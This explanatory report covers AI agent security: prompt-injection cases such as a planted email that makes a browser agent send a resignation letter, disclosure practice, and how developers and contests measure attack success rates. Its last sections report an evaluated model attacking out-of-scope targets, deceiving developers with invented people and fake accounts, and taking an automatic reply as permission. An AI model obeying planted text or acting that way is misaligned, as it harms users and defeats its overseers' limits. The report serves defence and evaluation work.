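# Security reporting on AI agent products: vendor warnings, red-team findings and how they are disclosed

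## What an AI agent product is, and how software flaws are normally disclosed

In an AI agent product, a language model takes actions through tools, such as browsing the web, editing files or running code, with a user's permissions. One example is ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent. These products read material written by strangers and act in the user's accounts, so an attacker can plant text that makes the product act against the user. Researchers who find such a weakness, and the companies that receive their reports, have to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Most of their practices come from older software. The central one is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes after a fix or an agreed date.

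### From chatbot to agent

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model together with scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. The scaffolding separates an agent from a chatbot.

Suppose an employee wants to set up an out-of-office reply before a holiday. A chatbot would write the text, which she would read and paste into her mail settings herself. With a browser agent, the scaffolding passes her request to the model, which returns a command to open her mailbox. The scaffolding carries out the command in her browser, where she is already logged in, and sends the text on the screen back to the model, which selects the next click. This loop repeats until the reply is set up, and she may not have looked at any of the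 steps in between.

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. The index covers 30 widely used agents and requires each to have write access to a computer and be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a browser or the device itself, and thirteen automate workflows inside companies.

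### Text that the model takes for an order

The out-of-office request comes from a demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI had trained a second model to attack the Atlas agent, and this model produced an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email in her inbox and sent the resignation letter instead. This took place in OpenAI's own testing, but the agent found the email by opening and reading the mailbox, which is what the user wanted the product to do.

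Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text that it reads as an instruction. It is indirect when the text is in a web page, email, file or comment, so the attacker doesn't need access to the product. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing what it should refuse. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, but is the victim in an indirect injection.

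This happens because a language model receives the employee's request, the scaffolding's standing instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection with queries that keep commands separate from data, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation. Developers can train it to give priority to the user's instructions, or mark the email as data, but in David C's view these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

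How much an attacker gains depends on what else the agent can reach. Willison names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, which gives the attacker something to steal; exposure to untrusted content, which gives the attacker a way in; and a way to send data out. The attacker needs all three to steal data. A mailbox provides them all, since it holds bank statements, accepts mail from anybody and sends mail to anybody.

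Willison's combination explains theft but not every harm. In the resignation case, nothing was stolen, and the attack needed only a planted email and an agent that could send another. An agent's permissions therefore matter as much as the secrets it can read. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also notes that an agent acts under a trusted identity, so the logs of an attack can look legitimate, which matters for reporting. In the resignation case, the mail server would show a letter from the employee's own account.

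### Flaws in the code and weaknesses in the model

Some attacks hijack an agent through flaws in the code around the model, without fooling the model itself. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports one such flaw, which the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but its code did not check that the click came from the user. Another extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail. Even a model that perfectly resisted planted text would have been just as exposed. A programmer can identify the missing check, add it, and show that forged clicks no longer work.

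In the resignation case, the software worked as its developers intended. It opened the mailbox, passed the text to the model and carried out the model's choice, so no check was missing in the same sense. The weakness is in the model's own behaviour, and OpenAI responded by training the model further against such attacks and strengthening the safeguards around it. NIST similarly separates ordinary flaws, such as those in authentication or memory management, from risks that arise from the model. It includes in the second group a model that does damage by pursuing the wrong objective, with no attacker involved.

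Many real attacks involve both the model's behaviour and the software around it. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes how researchers at Zenity Labs used a calendar invitation to make Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, read files on the user's computer and send them out, while still giving the user the expected answer. The attack exploited the model's behaviour, but Perplexity made its repair in the browser, before Zenity published. Similarly, in the cases Willison collected, vendors usually blocked the route by which the data left. That can be a good repair, but it leaves the model as open to planted text as before, so a vendor may describe a flaw as "fixed" while the underlying weakness remains.

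### The ordinary sequence

CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has worked on software flaws since 1988, describes coordinated disclosure in its *CERT Guide to CVD* as gathering information from finders, sharing it among those concerned, and telling the public about the flaw and its remedy. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work among a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor, sometimes a coordinator, and a deployer who installs the fix. If a mail program runs an attacker's code when someone opens a rigged attachment, the textbook process goes as follows.

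1. Private report. The finder writes to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. Some vendors run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope; OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes one that pays for injection attacks if the finder shows a realistic path to users' data. A user who never reads security news gets a head start, because the people who can repair her mail program learn of the flaw before they have to share it with the world.
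2. Reproduction. The vendor's analysts repeat the finder's steps and check that they get the same result. The user sees nothing of this, but it keeps engineers working on real faults.
3. Severity score. The vendor rates the flaw, commonly with CVSS, a standard score for vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Dangerous flaws can then go to the front of the queue, and the user's employer knows which update not to postpone.
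4. Fix. The vendor writes and tests a patch, or a workaround if it has no patch, and the reporter confirms that it works. For most users this is the only visible step: an update arrives and the program restarts.
5. Identifier. A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability. A numbering authority assigns it, and for many products that authority is the vendor itself. Scanners and security teams track flaws by these identifiers, so the user's bank can find the machines on which it still runs the old version.
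6. Advisory. The vendor publishes a security advisory, a notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. The user need not read it, provided that whoever looks after her computer does.
7. Publication. The finder releases a technical account. Other companies can look for the same mistake in their own products, some of which she also uses.

In practice, the order is looser. CERT/CC notes that phases can occur in a different order or repeat within a case, and the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) advise CNAs to assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, has the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond for 72 hours, the decision passes to a higher body. The rules also forbid CNAs to base the decision solely on the fact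 that a product uses AI, but whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability is disputed.

People who find a flaw customarily give the vendor 90 days before publishing the details, because otherwise they could wait forever for a fix. The best-known version of this deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. Its researchers had left the timing to vendors for over a decade (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, while evidence grew that attackers were finding the same flaws. Now a vendor has 90 days to get a fix to users. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team withholds the details for another 30 days so that people can install the update. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90, or up to 14 days later if a fix is about to ship. For a flaw that attackers already exploit,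 the limit is seven days.

By July 2025, vendors had released a fix before the details were published for all but 95 of the 2,131 flaws handled under this policy. This is the team's own count, and it measures how quickly vendors fix flaws, not how many attacks are prevented, which is harder to observe. Willis (2025) announced that the team would also name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of filing a report, without describing the flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a report made to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027, which shows that the same interval is still in use.

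### Where an agent strains the sequence

The usual disclosure process assumes that one company is responsible for the flaw, that the product comes in versions that don't change, that the attack works again when an analyst repeats it, and that the fix removes the flaw. People seldom need to state these assumptions about a mail program. The forged click in Claude for Chrome meets them fairly well, but all of them are harder to apply to prompt injection.

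Responsibility for fixing a flaw is unclear because agents are assembled from parts. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a company that sells an agent may have licensed the component that misbehaves. Users then connect tools from other suppliers, and Willison argues that no vendor can protect them from a dangerous combination of tools they chose themselves. Someone who finds a flaw may have several companies to report it to, with no assurance that any of them can fix the whole product.

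Listing affected version numbers in an advisory also suits a program on a laptop better than an agent, because the vendor can replace the agent's model on its own servers without changing the version number of the program on the laptop. A flaw's severity can depend on the user's settings as well. Manifold rated the Claude for Chrome flaw high by default and critical once a user had switched on the mode in which the agent acts without asking. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the public how patching an agent differs from patching traditional software.

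Chance also makes attacks harder to reproduce. In 2025, outside researchers reported an injection attack on ChatGPT that, according to OpenAI, worked 50 per cent of the time in testing with one particular user request. An analyst who tries such an attack once and sees nothing has learned little. If an attack works one time in twenty, twenty independent attempts will all fail about 36 per cent of the time, and the vendor could close a valid report as impossible to reproduce.

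The last assumption, that a fix removes the flaw, is the hardest to defend. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever stop it as completely as programmers can stop SQL injection. Further training can make an attack less likely to work, but a differently worded email may still succeed, which is one reason some people question whether reporting prompt injection privately achieves much. Ordinary code outside the model can still block an action completely, for example by denying privileged tools to an agent that reads strangers' email.

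### The documents a product may generate

In rough chronological order, an agent product can leave this trail:

1. System card: the developer's report on a model's tests and risks at release. It may say little about the agent built on that model; Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of their 30 products.
2. Outside evaluation: the findings of an independent group that tested the model or the agent, before or after release.
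3. Vendor warning: the maker's statement, in a launch post, help page, label or README file, that using the product carries a stated security risk.
4. Private report: the finder's account of a flaw, addressed to the vendor or a coordinator.
5. Advisory: the vendor's public notice of the flaw and its remedy, with a CVE if an authority has assigned one.
6. Research post: the finder's own public account, usually with more technical detail than the advisory.
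7. Report to a regulator: the notice that a company sends to an authority where the law requires one, sometimes before the public hears anything.

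## Measuring an agent's resistance to attack and publishing the figures

Developers usually test how well an agent resists prompt injection before they release it, and report the result as an attack success rate. This can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ widely. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it ran an automated attacker 200 times in each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 0.56 per cent of its attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports both figures.

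### How a developer builds the test

A test starts with scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 41 scenarios for a public competition and describe them in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Each has an ordinary user task, a place where the attacker can put text, a harmful action the attacker tries to cause, and rules for deciding whether it happened. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and wins if the assistant marks a different email, about a critical contract deadline, as read and leaves it out of its summary.

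In most of these scenarios, a program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model then grades the agent's final reply. The attack counts as successful only if the agent took the action and its reply gives the user no hint of it. If an agent marked the email as read and then told the user so, the attack would be recorded as a failure, although the agent had done what the attacker wanted. Without the concealment rule, the same behaviour would produce a higher attack success rate.

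The attacks can come from a fixed list of known ones, a program that revises its attacks as it goes, or a group of people. A fixed list is cheap to run and puts every model through the same test, but it soon goes out of date. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences with a reported attack success rate of 0 per cent that then failed against attackers who adapted.

"Adaptive" can also mean different things. Anthropic used Shade, a tool from the AI security company Gray Swan, for two of its Opus 5 tests. For computer use, in which the model operates a graphical interface, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. For coding, it developed attacks against earlier models in the same scenarios, and Anthropic then ran them against Opus 5. The 0.56 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well attacks developed against Opus 5 itself would have worked. Human attackers may do better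 still. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that security researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

The developer also has to decide whether to test the model alone or with its safeguards. Many of Anthropic's products run probes, which scan incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Some also offer auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, attacks succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time against the model alone and 0.08 per cent of the time with auto mode on. The higher figure is more relevant to a company that builds its own agent on the model, since it may not have Anthropic's product safeguards. The lower figure is relevant to someone who uses Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent product that can work in a browser, with auto mode on.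 Cowork still runs the probes when auto mode is off, but Anthropic did not include that configuration in the browser test, so neither figure describes it.

Results for one kind of work don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment all failed, while a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had an attack success rate of 0.45 per cent in the coding test of July 2026 and 29.7 per cent in the browser test, both without safeguards. For Opus 4.8, the setting that lets a model reason at length before it acts was associated with a lower rate in coding (7.03 per cent, against 17.44 without it) but a higher one in the browser (31.5 against 17.8).

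An attack success rate depends on the denominator. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for a verdict only if it seemed promising. Their 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of 271,588 attempts but 12.8 per cent of 67,634 submissions. The published rates use attempts. Some attacks never reach the model because the agent doesn't open the page that contains them. If an agent opens 40 of 100 pages containing attacks and is hijacked 4 times, the rate is 4 per cent of pages or 10 per cent of encounters. Anthropic's browser figures use encounters as the denominator, which better measures the model's own resistance.

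### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent over 10 attempts and 63 per cent over 100. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of roughly 1 per cent for its browser agent and called this "meaningful risk", and the calculation above supports that description.

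Measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, and the Opus 5 card gives results for 1 and 15 attempts on a newer one.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
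| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed in 2 per cent of attempts on half the scenarios and never on the other half, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario succeeds is only 43 per cent. Opus 5's computer-use results are an extreme case. With reasoning on, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all of them in one scenario out of 14. The average success rate was 0.54 per cent, but the rate in that scenario was about 7.5 per cent, which is the more relevant figure for a user whose work resembles it.

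The formula can also understate the danger, because it uses a rate taken from single attempts, and an attacker who studies each failure should have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. The evidence for this from the competition is weak. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants as a group did not become much more efficient as the contest went on. But they could switch between models and scenarios whenever they liked, which may hide what one persistent attacker would learn. Real attackers also risk being caught, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

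An attacker who plants text on a public page can try it once on many people's agents instead of many times on one person's. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 1 per cent chance of obeying the text, the expected number of hijacked agents is 100. This holds whether or not the outcomes are independent, but if they are closely linked, the attacker may hijack no agents with one page and thousands with the next.

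### Anthropic's figures for its browser agent

Anthropic has published rates for its browser extension, Claude in Chrome (originally Claude for Chrome), since the pilot of August 2025. The pilot figure in the table comes from a press report, *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The last three rows come from Anthropic's 2026 launch post, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Sonnet and Fable are other Claude model lines.

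| Published | Model | Test | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | None | 23.6% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Adaptive program, 100 attempts per environment | None | 8.0% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Same | Improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Attacks by professional red-teamers, 129 environments, 10 attempts each | None | 31.5% |
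| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Same | Auto mode | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same | None | 3.7% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same | Auto mode | 0% |
| 2026 launch post | Opus 4.5 | Attacks by professional red-teamers | None | 17.6% |
| 2026 launch post | Opus 4.5 | Same | Probes, as of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| 2026 launch post | Fable 5 | Same | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

Anthropic changed the test along the way, so the figures from 23.6 per cent down to zero do not form a single trend. It retired the older test after Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 all scored 0 per cent on it without any added safeguards, and moved to one with stronger attacks. With the best safeguards of November 2025, Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 1.4 per cent on the old test and 16.7 per cent on the new one, about twelve times as high. Anthropic had also turned on extended reasoning and replaced the grader,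 so the stronger attacks may not account for the whole difference. However, the new grader produces fewer false positives, which should, if anything, have lowered the rate.

The effect of the safeguards changed even more. They cut Opus 4.5's attack success rate from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent on the old test, but only from 17.6 to 16.7 per cent on the new one. The 2025 safeguards stopped most of the attacks that Anthropic was testing at the time, but hardly any of those that professional red-teamers supplied later. The July 2026 figure of 0 per cent could also rise when the safeguards are tested against new attacks.

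Resistance has still improved, but unevenly. In the launch post, Opus 5's rate on the new test was 3.8 per cent before safeguards, against 17.6 per cent for Opus 4.5, and both models faced the same attacks. The launch post and the July system card probably describe the same test. If they do, Opus 4.8 did worse without safeguards than the older Opus 4.5.

Finding no successful attacks in 129 environments also does not rule out success in a small share of others. If Anthropic had drawn the environments at random from everything an agent might meet, the result would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3 per cent of environments. Anthropic instead chose environments in which the model was certain to see the attack, so the calculation is only a guide to how little 129 cases can rule out.

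Later documents also compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but its summary notes a greater tendency than in previous models to follow malicious instructions. The launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), simply calls the model more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was largely as resistant as the frontier models in adaptive coding and computer-use tests, but less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical interfaces.

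A model's name doesn't always identify its safeguards either. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. As thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta give

Other developers publish less than Anthropic about their models' resistance to injection attacks. VentureBeat compared the developers' documents when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were current. Anthropic reported injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browser use. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reported one test, of known attacks on the connectors that link the model to other services. It gave a single score and no figures for repeated attempts. VentureBeat found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models. For Meta's Llama models, it listed one benchmark, AgentDojo,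 with 97 tasks and no figures for repeated attempts.

OpenAI's connector score and Anthropic's browser rates can't be ranked against each other, because the attacks, the tasks and the number of tries all differ. The 50 per cent that OpenAI gave for one reported attack on ChatGPT differs from both because it measures one attack with one user request, whereas a system card averages over many.

The newer Gray Swan benchmark, which Anthropic ran on its own and its competitors' models for the Opus 5 card, comes closest to a common scale. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The other GPT-5.6 variants did worse, at 30.4 per cent for Terra and 43.9 per cent for Luna.

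Anthropic competes with the developers of the other models, so an independent repeat of these measurements would be useful. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through public services that may include some, which if anything favours the others. It also warns readers not to compare Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, because participants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks. All the models were tested through developer interfaces, and a finished product such as ChatGPT Atlas has its own safeguards and could do better or worse.

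### Public competitions

Much of this testing goes back to a contest that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by several developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. The models appeared under anonymous names. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, which participants could appeal to human experts. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario it faced.

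Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, against 5.7 per cent for attacks typed straight into the chat. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4 per cent, but the organisers apparently divided by user sessions instead.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark called ART and ran it on 19 models. With one try per scenario, attacks succeeded in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, the success rate was close to 100 per cent for most models. By mid-2026, Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, and Anthropic had stopped reporting ART scores.

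Dziemian and colleagues describe the next competition, which was held in late 2025 and covered only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the 27.1 per cent of the earlier contest and do not show that agents had become several times safer, because the scenarios and the method of counting had changed and most attacks now also had to stay hidden from the user.

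Participants also had advantages that few criminals have. They could read the whole conversation before the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

The contest has become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty for indirect attacks on agents in the software that customers use, which Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. The bounty's results should be more informative about products than those of the earlier rounds. Anthropic had included a live bug bounty in previous system cards, but the bounty for Opus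 5 was not ready when that model's card came out.

The organisers have become more cautious about releasing attacks. In 2025, Zou and colleagues printed examples of successful attacks, sorted by strategy. They announced a public release of test cases but kept the leaderboard private, to discourage misuse and to stop developers from fitting their models to known attacks. In 2026, Dziemian and colleagues released the test environment without the attack texts, except for 95 attacks on the open model Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open ones. Only the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received the full set of attacks. Other researchers can ask the organisers to run the full benchmark for them.

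### Whether to publish the rates

The argument for publishing is that buyers can compare products and outsiders can check a company's claims. Anthropic's record supports this. It published a figure of 1.4 per cent in 2025 and later the result of a harder test on the same model, so anyone can see how far the earlier figure depended on the attacks used. A customer who has only a description of a product's defences has no such figures to check. How much independent evaluators may add depends on the terms of their access.

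The most serious objection to publishing these figures is that they can give false comfort, and they already have. The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* on the basis of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and said this excited him more than the other scores. On a help page for its Chrome extension, Anthropic gives a rate of "less than 0.08%" for Opus 4.8 against known effective techniques, which matches one success in the 1,290 attempts of the browser test with auto mode on. The figure is accurate, but users can't tell from it how the rate would change with new attacks or a different setting.

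Publishing the conditions next to the rate, including the higher rate without safeguards, is a better remedy than withholding the figure. Without it, that user would have only the word "safe" or "safer" to go on.

Tuning to the test is harder to prevent. Anthropic adds each new successful attack to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. This is a sensible way to protect users, but it makes old tests steadily easier. The company keeps the 129 browser environments out of training, but the attacks in them may still resemble ones in the library. Using new scenarios in every competition round is probably the best defence, although it means results can't be compared directly from one round to the next.

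Attackers can't use a success rate to write an attack, though a breakdown by type of work may at most show them which target is weaker. Publishing the attack texts is riskier because many of them transfer: Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families. They published their rates and methods but restricted the texts, which gives buyers most of the benefit with little of the risk. However, outsiders can't fully check the result without the organisers' cooperation.

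### What to look for in a system card

Before relying on a published rate, a reader should be able to find the following.

- The product, model version and settings that the developer tested. A rate for a model in a coding tool is poor evidence about the same model in a browser.
- The safeguards that were on, and whether customers get them by default. If the card has only a protected figure, a company building its own agent can't use it.
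- Who or what made the attacks, when, and whether the attacker practised on this model or an older one.
- The number of attempts per scenario, with the success rate after one attempt and after many.
- The number of scenarios, and how many gave way at least once. This shows whether a low average conceals a few tasks that fail often.
- What counted as success, who judged it, and whether the total includes attacks that the model never saw.
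- How much harm the successful attacks could do. Anthropic says all the successes against Fable 5 in its browser test were in low-severity scenarios, which matters more to a user than the difference between 0.3 per cent and zero.
- Whether the developer trained on similar attacks, and what changed since the last card. An older model's score on the new test is the quickest way to tell a better agent from an easier exam.

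## What outside evaluators may publish about an agent, and when

Most of the figures in a system card come from the developer. An outside body can check them before release only if the developer shares the unreleased model, and the developer usually sets conditions on what that body may publish. Users may therefore learn of a finding late or only in part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra before release and found that it sometimes attacked software outside the scope of its task. AISI published its full account 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model.

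### How an outsider comes to test an unreleased model

Testing of this kind is voluntary. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* recounts that the US government's AI safety institute (now CAISI) made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to test their models before and after release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, or pre-release versions of a model, since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the testers of its o3 model, including the nonprofit evaluator METR, had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. OpenAI added that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide which findings to include.

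Evaluators often test a model with some of its safeguards off. With the safeguards on, a failed attack could mean either that the model can't carry it out or that a filter stopped it. AISI tests models with the developers' cyber classifiers (the filters that block help with hacking) switched off so that it can measure what the model itself can do.

The contracts behind this access rarely become public. A Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, describes one that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. This restriction causes disputes because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a description of how a company monitors its agents might help a competitor, but readers need it to judge whether an agent could avoid the monitor.

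Irregular, a commercial security firm, lists its three test suites in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing, but the thanks don't show who paid for the work or approved the text. AISI is a government body, so it doesn't rely on developers for income, though it still relies on them for access. In its August 2026 account of its own testing incident, AISI described the test conditions in detail but did not mention whether Anthropic or OpenAI could ask for changes.

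Some evaluators take money from the company they examine. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against other significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, including holding no equity in the company. Accenture is probably too large to depend on one client, but the joint business still gives it a reason to please Anthropic.

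### Early access and dependence on the vendor

Close access helped CAISI find an attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the CAISI team used early access to learn how the product worked, then attacked the released version. The team found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the full chain worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where she had logged in.

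A tester who knew the product less well might have stopped at the two seemingly harmless flaws. Because CAISI reported privately, OpenAI could also work on a fix before telling the public in September. But the team found the flaws after release, so users still had some exposure despite the early access.

Developers argue that they can't publish everything an evaluator sees. Anthropic says some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it prefers to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and conclusions. Reuters also reports a worry that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival.

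Evaluators want earlier access and more control over what they publish. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety group Apollo Research, argues that testing only the final version comes too late, because a model can do damage while the developer's own staff are using it. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this because it has become one of OpenAI's evaluators. But more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

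Critics doubt that an evaluator can be independent while the developer controls its access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, have described this pressure themselves. They investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

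OpenAI removed non-public information from the researchers' report, and the researchers edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions and said that nothing else they considered important was missing. But they also wrote that they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An evaluator can therefore soften a report even when no contract requires it. Agreeing on a right to publish before the work starts would reduce this pressure but not remove it, because the developer could still refuse to invite the evaluator back.

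### AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

AISI placed a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security test with limits on what it was allowed to attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside those limits in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous main model, and zero for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. Astra also invented people to deceive the software's developers, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

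AISI then tightened the instructions, naming the local systems that Astra was allowed to attack and ruling out everything else. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

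AISI's 29.2 per cent figure comes from giving Astra a hacking task with the classifiers off, so it is not the chance that the released model will attack a stranger's software when asked to tidy a spreadsheet. The released product has classifiers, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. The main limitation AISI gives is that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation, but AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside one.

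The comparison between models is more useful than the rate itself. Under AISI's conditions, Astra completed these attacks more than four times as often as Sol. A company that lets Astra write and publish code should therefore limit what the agent can reach, and should not approve its permission requests automatically or out of habit.

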